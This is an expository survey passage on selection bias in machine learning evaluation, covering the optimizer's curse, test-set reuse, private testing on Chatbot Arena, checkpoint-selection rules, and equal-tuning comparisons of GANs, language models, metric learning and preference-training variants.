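The same effect occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* cites the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the version that affects a single decision-maker with several options. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the term "optimizer's curse" comes from their paper. In their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's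 true value by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then wins on merit more often. But it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, according to a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader found an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. Even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time in this case, the winner's score would still be 2.7 points too high on average with noise of 5 points.

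### Overfitting the selection set

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the problem was serious in ordinary machine learning experiments, and that a search can keep improving the selection score while making the model worse. In one experiment, they tuned a classifier on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validation error, which guided the search, fell throughout. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the particular sample.

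They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one scale setting for all the input features, and the flexible version had a separate one for each. Since the flexible version could imitate the simple one, ideal tuning would have made it at least as good. But the simple version was significantly better on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was significantly better on only one. On the heart dataset, the flexible version had a lower cross-validation error (a sum of squares of 37.0, against 42.6) but misclassified more of the test cases (22.8%, against 16.7%). Anyone choosing between them by cross-validation would have picked the worse model and overestimated its performance.

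Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from two evaluation shortcuts that researchers were using at the time. One was to tune the settings on the first five of 100 random splits of a dataset and use the median settings for all the splits, so some test items had already influenced the tuning. This lowered the reported error by up to 1.01 points, with the largest drop on the heart dataset. On that dataset, three classifiers differed by only 0.14 points when they were tuned separately for every split. The other shortcut was to tune once on the whole dataset before cross-validation, which lowered the reported error by up to 1.19 points.

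These biases were large enough to make one classifier falsely appear best. When Cawley and Talbot tuned all three classifiers separately for every split, none was significantly better than the others across the 13 datasets. When they let one of them use the median shortcut, it became significantly better than the other two. Letting all three use the shortcut did not remove the bias, because it helped some more than others. On five of the datasets, it favoured the same classifier significantly more than one of the other two. Such shortcuts tend to favour the methods whose tuning is most prone to overfitting.

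Part of the median shortcut's advantage remained in an artificial experiment in which all the training and test sets were separate, so reused test items did not cause that part. It arose because the median of five tuning runs tends to give better settings than a single run. This improvement is real, but it comes from the tuning procedure rather than the classifier.

### How large the bias is in practice

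Two studies from 2026 measured selection bias on large collections of datasets and appear to disagree about whether it grows with the number of candidates.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared correct and deliberately flawed procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets. Scores were in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). Rescaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset, an error that textbooks often warn against, made almost no difference. Screening algorithms on the test data and keeping the best raised the average AUC by 0.013, whether the screen included 1, 5 or 11 algorithms.

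Roth attributes the lack of growth to the algorithms making similar errors. If they all do well or badly on the same rows, testing more of them adds few new chances to be lucky. That could explain slow growth, but not the result for a single algorithm, where there is nothing to choose between and κ is zero. Roth counts even a single evaluation on the test data as selection, but looking at a score does not raise it. The 0.013 therefore probably reflects some other difference between the flawed and the correct procedure, and is a poor estimate of what choosing among algorithms adds.

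In another experiment, Roth got a much clearer answer by training random forests, which make random choices during training, with up to 100 seeds per dataset and keeping the best score. The inflation grew steadily with the number of seeds. Roth fitted a logarithmic curve to it, but the simple formula e·κ_K works as well, matching all five measurements to three decimal places when e is 0.0105.

| Seeds tried (K) | κ | Measured inflation (AUC) | 0.0105 × κ |
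|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Logistic regression, which gives the same model for every seed, showed no inflation. The size of the effect is less certain than its growth, since Roth measured an inflation of 0.045 from ten seeds in a separate experiment.

Roth also let the flawed procedure choose among up to 19 configurations of three algorithms by their test scores, and compared the chosen configuration with a random one. The advantage rose from 0.022 with 5 configurations to 0.044 with 19. Some of this advantage was real, because some configurations were better than others, and the rest was luck. The seed experiment helps separate the two, assuming that all seeds are equally good and any advantage from choosing among them is luck. On datasets with 10,000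 rows, choosing the best of ten seeds gained only 0.005, but choosing the best of ten configurations still gained 0.039. Roth estimates that luck accounted for 88% of the advantage from choosing configurations at 2,000 rows and only about 10% at 10,000.

The other study, *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), began with a mistake in its authors' own work on Orcetra, an AutoML program that searches automatically for a good model. Given a nominal 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra beat two established programs, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But it had scored every model it tried on the test data and reported the best, while the other two had chosen their models without it.

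Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison with a separate validation set and recorded every model's test score. On classification tasks, the best test score so far exceeded the test score of the model with the best validation score by 0.11 accuracy points after 2 models, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80. They had expected a difference of up to 1.30 points, based on the formula e·√(2 ln K) with 40 models.

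Several things explain the gap between 0.27 and 1.30. The expression √(2 ln K) only roughly approximates κ_K and is too large at these values. The new searches also tried a median of 16 models, not 40. Correcting both brings the expected figure down to about 0.85. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the rest to the shared test rows, whose common error cancels when the program compares models. They also compared the winner with a model that the validation set had already chosen well, whereas the formula compares it with an average candidate. On two thirds of the datasets, both methods of choosing gave the same test score. The largest difference was 3.25 points.

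A bias of 0.27 points can still change which system wins when scores are close. On classification tasks, Orcetra's original median lead over its better rival was 0.10 points. In one set of 104 searches, choosing by test score gave Orcetra 37.5% of the wins, and choosing by validation score gave it 32.7%. On the 143 datasets in the full repeat, however, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, so selection explains only a small part of the drop. Most of the rest came from computing time, since the original version used a median of 120 seconds instead of 60.

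The evidence that the bias grows with the number of candidates is therefore stronger than the evidence against it. The only result showing no growth comes from Roth's screening experiment, which also found an effect where selection was impossible. The AutoML bias does grow more slowly than the formula for equal candidates predicts. Between 2 and 80 candidates, κ rises about fourfold, while the measured bias rose about two and a half times. Few of the searches reached 80 models, which would flatten the curve, and a search that keeps trying similar models adds few independent chances of a high score.

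### Why years of test-set reuse did less damage than feared

One search can inflate a score within a minute, but thousands of researchers using the same test set for years does not seem to have made its scores worthless. Roth cites the 11% to 14% drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set as evidence of such inflation, but the drop was smaller for the more accurate recent models, which counts against that explanation. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

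Machine learning contests provide a further check. Kaggle, a company that hosts them, divides the hidden test data in two, as *The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Hardt, explains. Competitors see their scores on one part on a public leaderboard during the contest, and the other part decides the final, private ranking. Competitors had often complained on Kaggle's forums that public scores were inflated. Rebecca Roelofs and co-authors compared the two rankings in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), they found that public scores were a remarkably good guide to the private order, even in contests with thousands of teams. However, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the site, shows some competitions with large average gaps between public and private scores.

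These findings are compatible with the formula, because luck adds little to the best score on a large test set. The ImageNet test that researchers reused has 50,000 images. At 75% accuracy, the noise in a score is about 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would gain only about 0.6 points from luck. Models scored on the same images share some of that noise, which makes the gain smaller still. On a test of 60 mathematics problems at 50% accuracy, the noise is 6.5 points, and the best of 16 equally good, independent candidates would gain more than 11 points from luck.

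### Choosing which model to publish

Selection can also happen between the test and the public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, users compare two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, excluding ties.

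In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the leaderboard for image questions. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and no academic laboratory had any. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

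Singh and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by submitting more versions of a model, with true strengths scattered around a rating of 1,200. The expected rating of the best version rose with the number submitted, but the paper reports the size of the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Because the simulated versions differed in strength, part of either gain comes from finding a better model.

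In a test on the real leaderboard, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is due to luck alone, while the gap between the different versions may also reflect a real difference.

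The ratings of the two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation of the noise in each rating was about 11 points. The best of 27 identical versions would then be overrated by about 21 points. That is enough to overtake several close competitors, but much less than the 100 points in the paper's summary.

The operators replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases, not the highest score from private testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, since a company could still test dozens of models, release the best-scoring one and keep the other results private. Luck from private testing doesn't affect the published rating if it uses only votes cast after the company made its choice, but some of that luck remains if earlier votes count. In either case, the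 company has learned which version Arena voters prefer, which is a real advantage on the Arena but may not carry over to other uses.

Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues collected a larger share of users' questions by running three versions instead of one. When they then trained models with Arena data, increasing its share of the training mixture from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Such a gain would remain if new votes were collected, so correcting for selection bias would not remove it.

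*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing the results of every private test and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The Decoder reported that the operators disputed that submitting several versions automatically brings an advantage, but were reviewing some of the recommendations, including fairer rules for choosing which models users see. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the Arena shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. When the paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, its abstract attributed the 27 private versions to "one provider" and no longer named Meta.

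## Did the training help, or the choice of checkpoint?

A single training run can leave ten or more checkpoints, so a team can have a choice of scores even without 27 private models. If the checkpoint reported for a new training method beats the baseline's, the method may train better models, or the researchers may have been more skilful or luckier in choosing its checkpoint than the baseline's.

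### Four ways to choose

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint. It needs no validation data, and it leaves no choice of checkpoint if the researcher fixes the length of the run in advance.

A second rule is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative log-likelihood. The researcher shows the model a question with its reference answer, records the probability p that the model gives to each successive word or word fragment of the answer, and averages −log p. This takes little compute because the model does not have to write anything. But the loss depends on the wording of the reference answer as well as on whether the model can solve the problem. A checkpoint that gives every word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives every word 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, so the rule would choose the first even if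 the second solves more problems when it writes its own answers.

Researchers can measure accuracy directly by having each checkpoint answer the validation questions, then keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. This takes more computation, and the result is noisy if there are few questions.

The fourth rule, checkpoint agreement, doesn't need an answer key. All the checkpoints answer the same questions, and the researcher keeps the one that most often gives the most common answer. If seven of ten checkpoints answer 42, each of the seven gets a point, whether or not 42 is right.

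### Three different gains

Chang and colleagues compared these rules in supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing language model on questions with written answers. They separate three claims that a paper can easily confuse. Let A(c) be the accuracy of checkpoint c on test items that played no part in the choice. For a rule that chooses with n validation examples, the three quantities are

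G(n) = A(chosen checkpoint) − A(final checkpoint)

H(n) = G(n) − G_loss(n)

D = G(all) − G(32)

G is a selection rule's gain over keeping the final checkpoint. H is its gain over choosing by validation loss with the same examples. D is its gain from using all available validation examples instead of 32. A rule can have positive H and D even if G is zero.

The main analysis covers 60 mathematical training runs in 19 configurations. Each configuration is a combination of model, dataset and training settings, usually run with three seeds. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had up to 14 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues used up to 313 validation examples to choose checkpoints, which they scored on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K or on 500 problems from MATH. These runs already existed when they planned the analysis. To check the result, they fixed the procedure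 in writing and then trained 12 new models in four configurations on common-sense questions, with 1,024 questions for validation and 4,000 for testing.

The table gives the results in percentage points. The brackets contain 95% intervals, calculated by resampling the configurations. If an interval includes zero, the result doesn't show whether the rule helped or hurt.

| Rule | Over final checkpoint (G) | Over loss-based choice (H) | More validation data (D) |
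|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | +0.01 [−0.33, 0.35] | +0.71 [0.25, 1.22] | +0.32 [0.10, 0.56] |
| Mathematics: agreement | +0.15 [−0.08, 0.37] | +0.85 [0.36, 1.40] | +0.29 [0.11, 0.50] |
| Mathematics: loss | −0.70 [−1.37, −0.09] | 0 by definition | +0.05 [−0.05, 0.14] |
| Common sense: accuracy | +0.09 [−0.06, 0.22] | +1.05 [0.47, 1.39] | +0.87 [0.55, 1.32] |
| Common sense: agreement | +0.12 [−0.03, 0.28] | +1.08 [0.50, 1.50] | +0.27 [0.17, 0.37] |
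| Common sense: loss | −0.96 [−1.38, −0.26] | 0 by definition | +0.42 [−0.22, 1.13] |

Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy clearly beat choosing by loss, and more validation data clearly helped, but neither clearly improved on using the final checkpoint. In the mathematical runs, choosing by accuracy with only 32 examples gave a checkpoint that was on average 0.31 points worse than the final one. Using all the examples gave one that was 0.01 points better, so the extra data mostly made up for the harm of choosing with too few examples.

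Results also varied considerably around the averages. Choosing by accuracy beat the final checkpoint in 9 of the 19 mathematical configurations and did worse in the other 10. Chang and colleagues then reused 12 of the GSM8K runs with 1,024 new validation questions. Choosing by accuracy scored 0.35 points higher than the final checkpoint, but the interval, from −0.36 to 1.34, included zero.

The best checkpoint is hard to find because, with a few hundred validation problems, the noise in the scores is larger than the difference the researcher is trying to detect. For a rough estimate, suppose that two checkpoints are equally accurate, but on 10% of 305 validation problems one is right and the other wrong. The gap between their validation scores then has a standard deviation of √(0.1/305), or 1.8 points. In the 75 runs of the original collection, the checkpoint with the highest test score was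 on average only 0.97 points above the final one, and some of that lead was luck.

The unresolved gains do not prove that the final checkpoint is as good as any other. All the runs were short, at 249 to 756 training steps, and used small datasets. The learning rate also fell steadily towards the end of each run, which tends to produce a good final checkpoint. In longer or less stable training, the final checkpoint may be easier to beat.

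Some evidence suggests that the choice of checkpoint can matter more in reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a selection rule based on uncertainty. With one training set, DeepScaleR, the rule found the best checkpoint in 9 of 12 comparisons, against 2 for keeping the last checkpoint and none for choosing by validation reward. Its average advantage over the next-best rule was 1.1 to 2.9 points. With two other training sets, it came first in only 6 and 5 of 12 comparisons. These results come from the researchers who designed the rule.

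### Why beating a poor rule is not better training

Choosing by accuracy improved on the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points. Nearly all of its 0.71-point advantage in the table came from the other rule, which did 0.70 points worse than the final checkpoint.

Suppose a team takes two checkpoints from the same training run. It chooses one by validation loss and calls it the "baseline", then chooses the other by validation accuracy and calls it the "new method". If the mathematical runs are typical, the team will report an average gain of about 0.7 points, although it has not changed the training method. Held-out test data protect against selection bias, but they would not remove this gain, because the baseline was chosen by a worse rule and the two checkpoints really do differ.

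Reporting the final checkpoints of both methods would expose this trick, as long as both had the same training budget. Choosing both checkpoints by the same rule would also remove it in this example, because the two runs are identical. When the methods differ, the same rule can still favour one of them.

### Choosing and scoring on the same items

Chang and colleagues also measured the effect of choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same test items. They split the items in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. They repeated this with 200 random splits for each of 75 runs.

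The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half of the items used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half (interval −0.22 to 0.34). This difference, called same-item optimism, is selection bias within a single training run, and here it accounted for almost all of the apparent gain.

Choosing by agreement produced a smaller illusory gain, with an increase of 0.28 points on the first half and a loss of 0.03 on the second. This rule doesn't use the correct answers, so it is less likely to favour a checkpoint that happened to get those items right. It can still do so, because the common answers are often correct.

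### A rule that reversed the result

A re-run of a robotics experiment shows how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter when two methods differ. Action Chunking Transformers (ACT) trains robots to copy human demonstrations. The trained control program, called a policy, predicts a sequence of movements at a time. During training, an extra component, the encoder, compresses each demonstrated sequence into a short code, which is supposed to capture differences between demonstrations. In use, the robot has no demonstration to encode, so the policy sets the code to zero.

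The 2023 paper that introduced ACT tested the encoder's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component. Without the encoder, average success on two simulated tasks fell from 35.3% to 2%. Kang (2026) repeated the ablation in *The Latent That Never Was* and could not reproduce a drop close to that size. While looking for the cause, Kang compared the final checkpoint from each training run with the one that had the lowest validation loss. The table gives success rates on one of the tasks, in which the robot passes a cube from one gripper to the other.

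| Training runs | Checkpoint | With encoder | Without encoder | Lead with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, 100,000 steps, 3 seeds | final | 78.8% | 74.5% | +4.4 |
| | lowest loss | 70.4% | 74.5% | −4.1 |
| Original code, 10,000 steps, 3 seeds | final | 58.6% | 63.1% | −4.5 |
| | lowest loss | 38.3% | 61.1% | −22.7 |
| Kang's code, 10,000 steps, 6 seeds | final | 66.0% | 59.8% | +6.2 |
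| | lowest loss | 60.0% | 49.6% | +10.4 |

In the longest runs, changing the rule for choosing a checkpoint turned a 4.4-point lead into a 4.1-point deficit. In Kang's own version of the code, the same change increased a lead, so choosing checkpoints by loss does not consistently favour either side.

Part of the explanation is that "lowest validation loss" meant different things for the two policies. The loss without the encoder is the error in predicting the demonstrated movements, while the loss with the encoder also includes a penalty, multiplied by ten, on the information in the code. In Kang's version, this penalty fell during training. When Kang ignored it and chose by prediction error alone, the chosen checkpoint was usually earlier. Two researchers could therefore both report choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss but apply different criteria, neither of which measures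 whether the robot completes the task.

The policy with the lowest loss was worse than the final one in five of the six cases in the table and equal to it in the other. For language models, choosing a checkpoint by loss also did worse than keeping the last one.

None of this settles whether the encoder helps. The 4.4-point lead rests on three seeds, with an approximate 95% interval of plus or minus 21 points. Kang repeated the comparison with ten pairs of seeds, using the original camera images instead of the lossily compressed ones used for the table. Averaged over both tasks, success was 3.3 points higher with the encoder, with an interval from −7.0 to 13.6. The length of training also changed which policy was ahead. No setting Kang tried lowered the success rate without the encoder to 2%, and the published drop remains unexplained.

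### When part of the gain is real

Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, found a case where same-item optimism did not account for the whole gain from choosing a checkpoint, so a reader would be wrong to ignore the improvement. The models used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to recognise the emotion a person felt while watching a film clip.

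They saved a checkpoint after each of 80 passes through the training data. They then split the test clips into two pools, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one pool and scored it on the other, then swapped the pools and repeated the process. To see what a larger search adds, they compared choosing among 5 evenly spaced checkpoints with choosing among all 80. The table gives the increase in accuracy for their main model, DGCNN, a neural network that represents the electrodes as a graph.

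| Training and test clips | Increase on the pool used for choosing | Increase on the other pool |
|---|---|---|
| Same recording session (SEED) | +6.24 | −1.24 [−2.67, 0.26] |
| Different sessions (SEED) | +8.06 | +4.47 [1.79, 7.25] |
| Different sessions (SEED-IV) | +7.95 | +4.27 [2.00, 6.53] |
| Different sessions (SEED-V) | +9.08 | +2.75 [0.79, 4.78] |

When all the clips came from one session, the larger search raised the score only on the clips used for selection. When the model was trained on one session and tested on another, 30% to 55% of the increase carried over to other clips. With a simpler neural network, a clear gain remained on only one of the three datasets.

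A likely reason for the gains across sessions is that the checkpoints really differed in how well they suited the new session, and labelled clips from that session showed which ones suited it better. Suo and colleagues do not claim that the change of session caused the different results. The two experiments also differed in the amount of training data and in how the data was prepared for DGCNN. Each dataset had only 15 or 16 participants, and all training runs used the same seed.

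The gain also depended on having correct answers from the test session. When Suo and colleagues chose checkpoints on a separate validation session, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 80 brought no clear improvement for either model on any dataset. A hospital that could label a few clips from each new recording might benefit from the larger search, but one that had to use the model immediately would not. The result therefore supports a claim about adapting a model to a new session with some labelled data, but does not show that the training produced a model that works on new sessions without that data.

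### Choosing a model for unfamiliar data

Computer vision researchers had met this problem several years earlier in domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work on unfamiliar kinds of data. A model might learn to recognise dogs from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then be tested on sketches. Each kind of image is called a domain. Since the researcher is not supposed to have access to labelled sketches, it is unclear what data to use to choose settings and checkpoints.

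In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that some researchers had not reported how they chose their checkpoints, so they may have used the test data. They argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and built a shared test system, DomainBed, with three selection rules. The first chooses by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and chooses the settings that do best on the domain left out. The third, called the oracle, uses labelled images from the test domain, which they did not consider a valid way to compare methods.

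The choice of rule made a large difference on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour gives a misleading clue to the answer. With the first rule, a method called invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. With the oracle, they scored 70.2% and 58.5%. Selection with the oracle used one part of the test domain and the final score used another, so same-item optimism does not explain this 11.7-point lead. The method could produce a better model, but results on the training domains did not show which settings would do so.

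Averaged over all seven datasets, the same method was 1.0 point behind ordinary training under the first rule and 0.3 points ahead with the oracle. But in the 2021 version of the paper, for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models, the method was behind on average under both rules, although it still led by about 10 points on Colored MNIST with the oracle. They concluded that none of the 13 specialised methods beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. Their table has one exception, CORAL, which led by 1.8 points under the second rule.

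Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, found a similar gap between usable rules and the oracle in more than 410,000 experiments. Their models were trained to recognise activities such as walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. For one type of network, combinations of specialised methods were 1.03 points worse than ordinary training when the researchers chose checkpoints on the training domains, but 2.80 points better with the oracle. On average, the usable rule achieved 53% of the oracle's gain on data from a new dataset and 26% with the phone in a new position on the body. But this oracle picked the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy and reported that accuracy, so part of its gain was same-item optimism, and a better rule could recover less of the missing gain than these percentages suggest.

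Attempts to design such a rule have so far done little to raise accuracy. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) used two image benchmarks to develop a rule for choosing training settings, then tested it unchanged on two others. It beat ordinary validation by 0.097 points on average, with an interval from −0.685 to 0.960, and did worse in 9 of 14 test domains. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept all the checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy and chose the one whose stated probabilities were most reliable. Over 360 runs, accuracy in the test domain rose by 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.50. The probabilities did become more reliable on average, which is useful when a person has to decide whether to trust a prediction.

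## Do new training algorithms beat equally tuned older ones?

Researchers usually choose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and other hyperparameters by trying many combinations. If they try far more combinations for a new algorithm than for the baseline, the comparison can show an improvement that came from the extra tuning rather than from the algorithm.

Suppose two algorithms are identical and their accuracy across randomly chosen settings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 50 settings for the one labelled "new" and two for the one labelled "baseline". Ignoring noise in the scores, the best of 50 settings is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of two is 0.56 above it, so the "new" algorithm leads by about 3.4 points on average. This lead would disappear only if the baseline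 got more trials. Fresh test items would not remove it, just as they would not correct for a poorly chosen baseline checkpoint.

### Three early re-tests

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many versions. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven, using almost the same network design for each and trying 100 random settings per version on each dataset. The versions were scored by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.

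Most GAN versions reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a worse version could beat a better one if it had a larger search budget. None consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original GAN paper. Differences on single datasets were large but did not always favor the same version. On photographs of faces, WGAN GP scored 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0, where lower is better, but on handwritten digits they scored 20.3 and 6.8. A paper that used only one of these datasets could have reported a large gain for either version, depending on the dataset.

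In language modelling, an older network design beat two newer ones once all three were re-tuned. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two designs that had beaten it in published comparisons, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which was found by an automatic search. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the best published results were 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for NAS. After tuning at 24 million parameters, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2. On another dataset, the LSTM and the highway network performed almost equally.

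Tuning helped the LSTM much more than the highway network. Melis and colleagues think this is probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly while developing it, which is hard to avoid. They also showed that copying settings from another dataset can give much worse results. On Wikitext-2, an LSTM with the best settings for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3, and tuning on Wikitext-2 lowered this to 65.9. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three designs on the same dataset.

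Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, for example so that a search engine can find more pictures of the same product. Papers in this field often reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only a small part of the available data, such as 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. The code also set an important hyperparameter of another old method, the triplet loss, to 1, although the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

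Some comparisons also changed the underlying network. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 7.6 points higher on a dataset of birds and 9.6 points higher on one of cars. Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network, tuned each with 50 rounds of automatic search on validation data, and trained each ten times with the best settings. Scores then barely rose from the 2006 methods to the 2019 ones. When the researchers combined four trained models per method, the contrastive loss scored highest on birds, and the best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 on products. Those gains held under equal tuning but were far smaller than the published ones.

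### Variants of preference training

Language models go through a second stage of training, called post-training, after they have learned to predict text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this with pairs of answers to the same question, one of them marked as better. It makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, compared with the probabilities given by a frozen copy of the original model. In symbols, the training algorithm minimises

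loss = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π(w) and π(l) are the model's probabilities for the better and the worse answer, π₀ stands for the frozen copy, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. Researchers have published many variants that change a part of this formula. One of them, SimPO, removes the frozen copy and divides the logarithm of each answer's probability by the answer's length.

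*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs in one shared code base. The largest experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's training problems with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. Plain DPO averaged 49.76% on the test problems, which was higher than eight of the variants and lower than the other eleven.

With 19 comparisons, some differences may look significant by luck. If the tests were independent and no variant differed from DPO, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO by this standard. The best, ORPO, led by 4.12 points with a p-value of 0.013. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring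 11.5 points lower.

This result does not show that the variants are equally good. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect a 1-point difference with 80% probability, but DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If a variant's scores had the same spread, its lead would have to exceed about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead may well be real, and a 1-point gain would have gone undetected.

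The seeds were also unreliable because a software bug kept them from affecting the order of the training data. Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. A variant called IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. This 3.1-point gap is hard to reconcile with Li's estimate that the choice of formula makes a difference of only about 1 point.

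Li used the same learning rate for all methods and did not tune the variants separately. This does not make the methods equally tuned, because the same setting can have different effects in different formulas. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but SimPO divides by the length of the answer. For an answer of 100 tokens (words or word fragments), it therefore gives each token a hundredth of the weight that DPO does at the same β. This setting may explain part of SimPO's deficit.

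### Rankings that depend on size and scoring

Li also compared DPO and several alternatives at different model sizes. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and SGRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while lenient scoring searches the whole response for the number.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters, strict | 7 billion, strict | 7 billion, lenient |
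|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% | not reported |
| SGRPO | 58.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Among the methods tested at both sizes, SFT fell from first to last. Under lenient scoring, SimPO ranked fourth of five at 7 billion parameters, and the gap between first and last was half as large. Much of the reversal therefore came from a change in how reliably the models followed the answer format.

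The format had an even larger effect on the 3-billion-parameter model. Before post-training, the model scored 62.9% with lenient scoring but 10.69% with strict scoring. After SFT, it scored 44.3% with lenient scoring and 18.0% with strict scoring. A paper that used only the strict score would report a gain of more than 7 points, even though the model had become almost 19 points worse at producing the right number.

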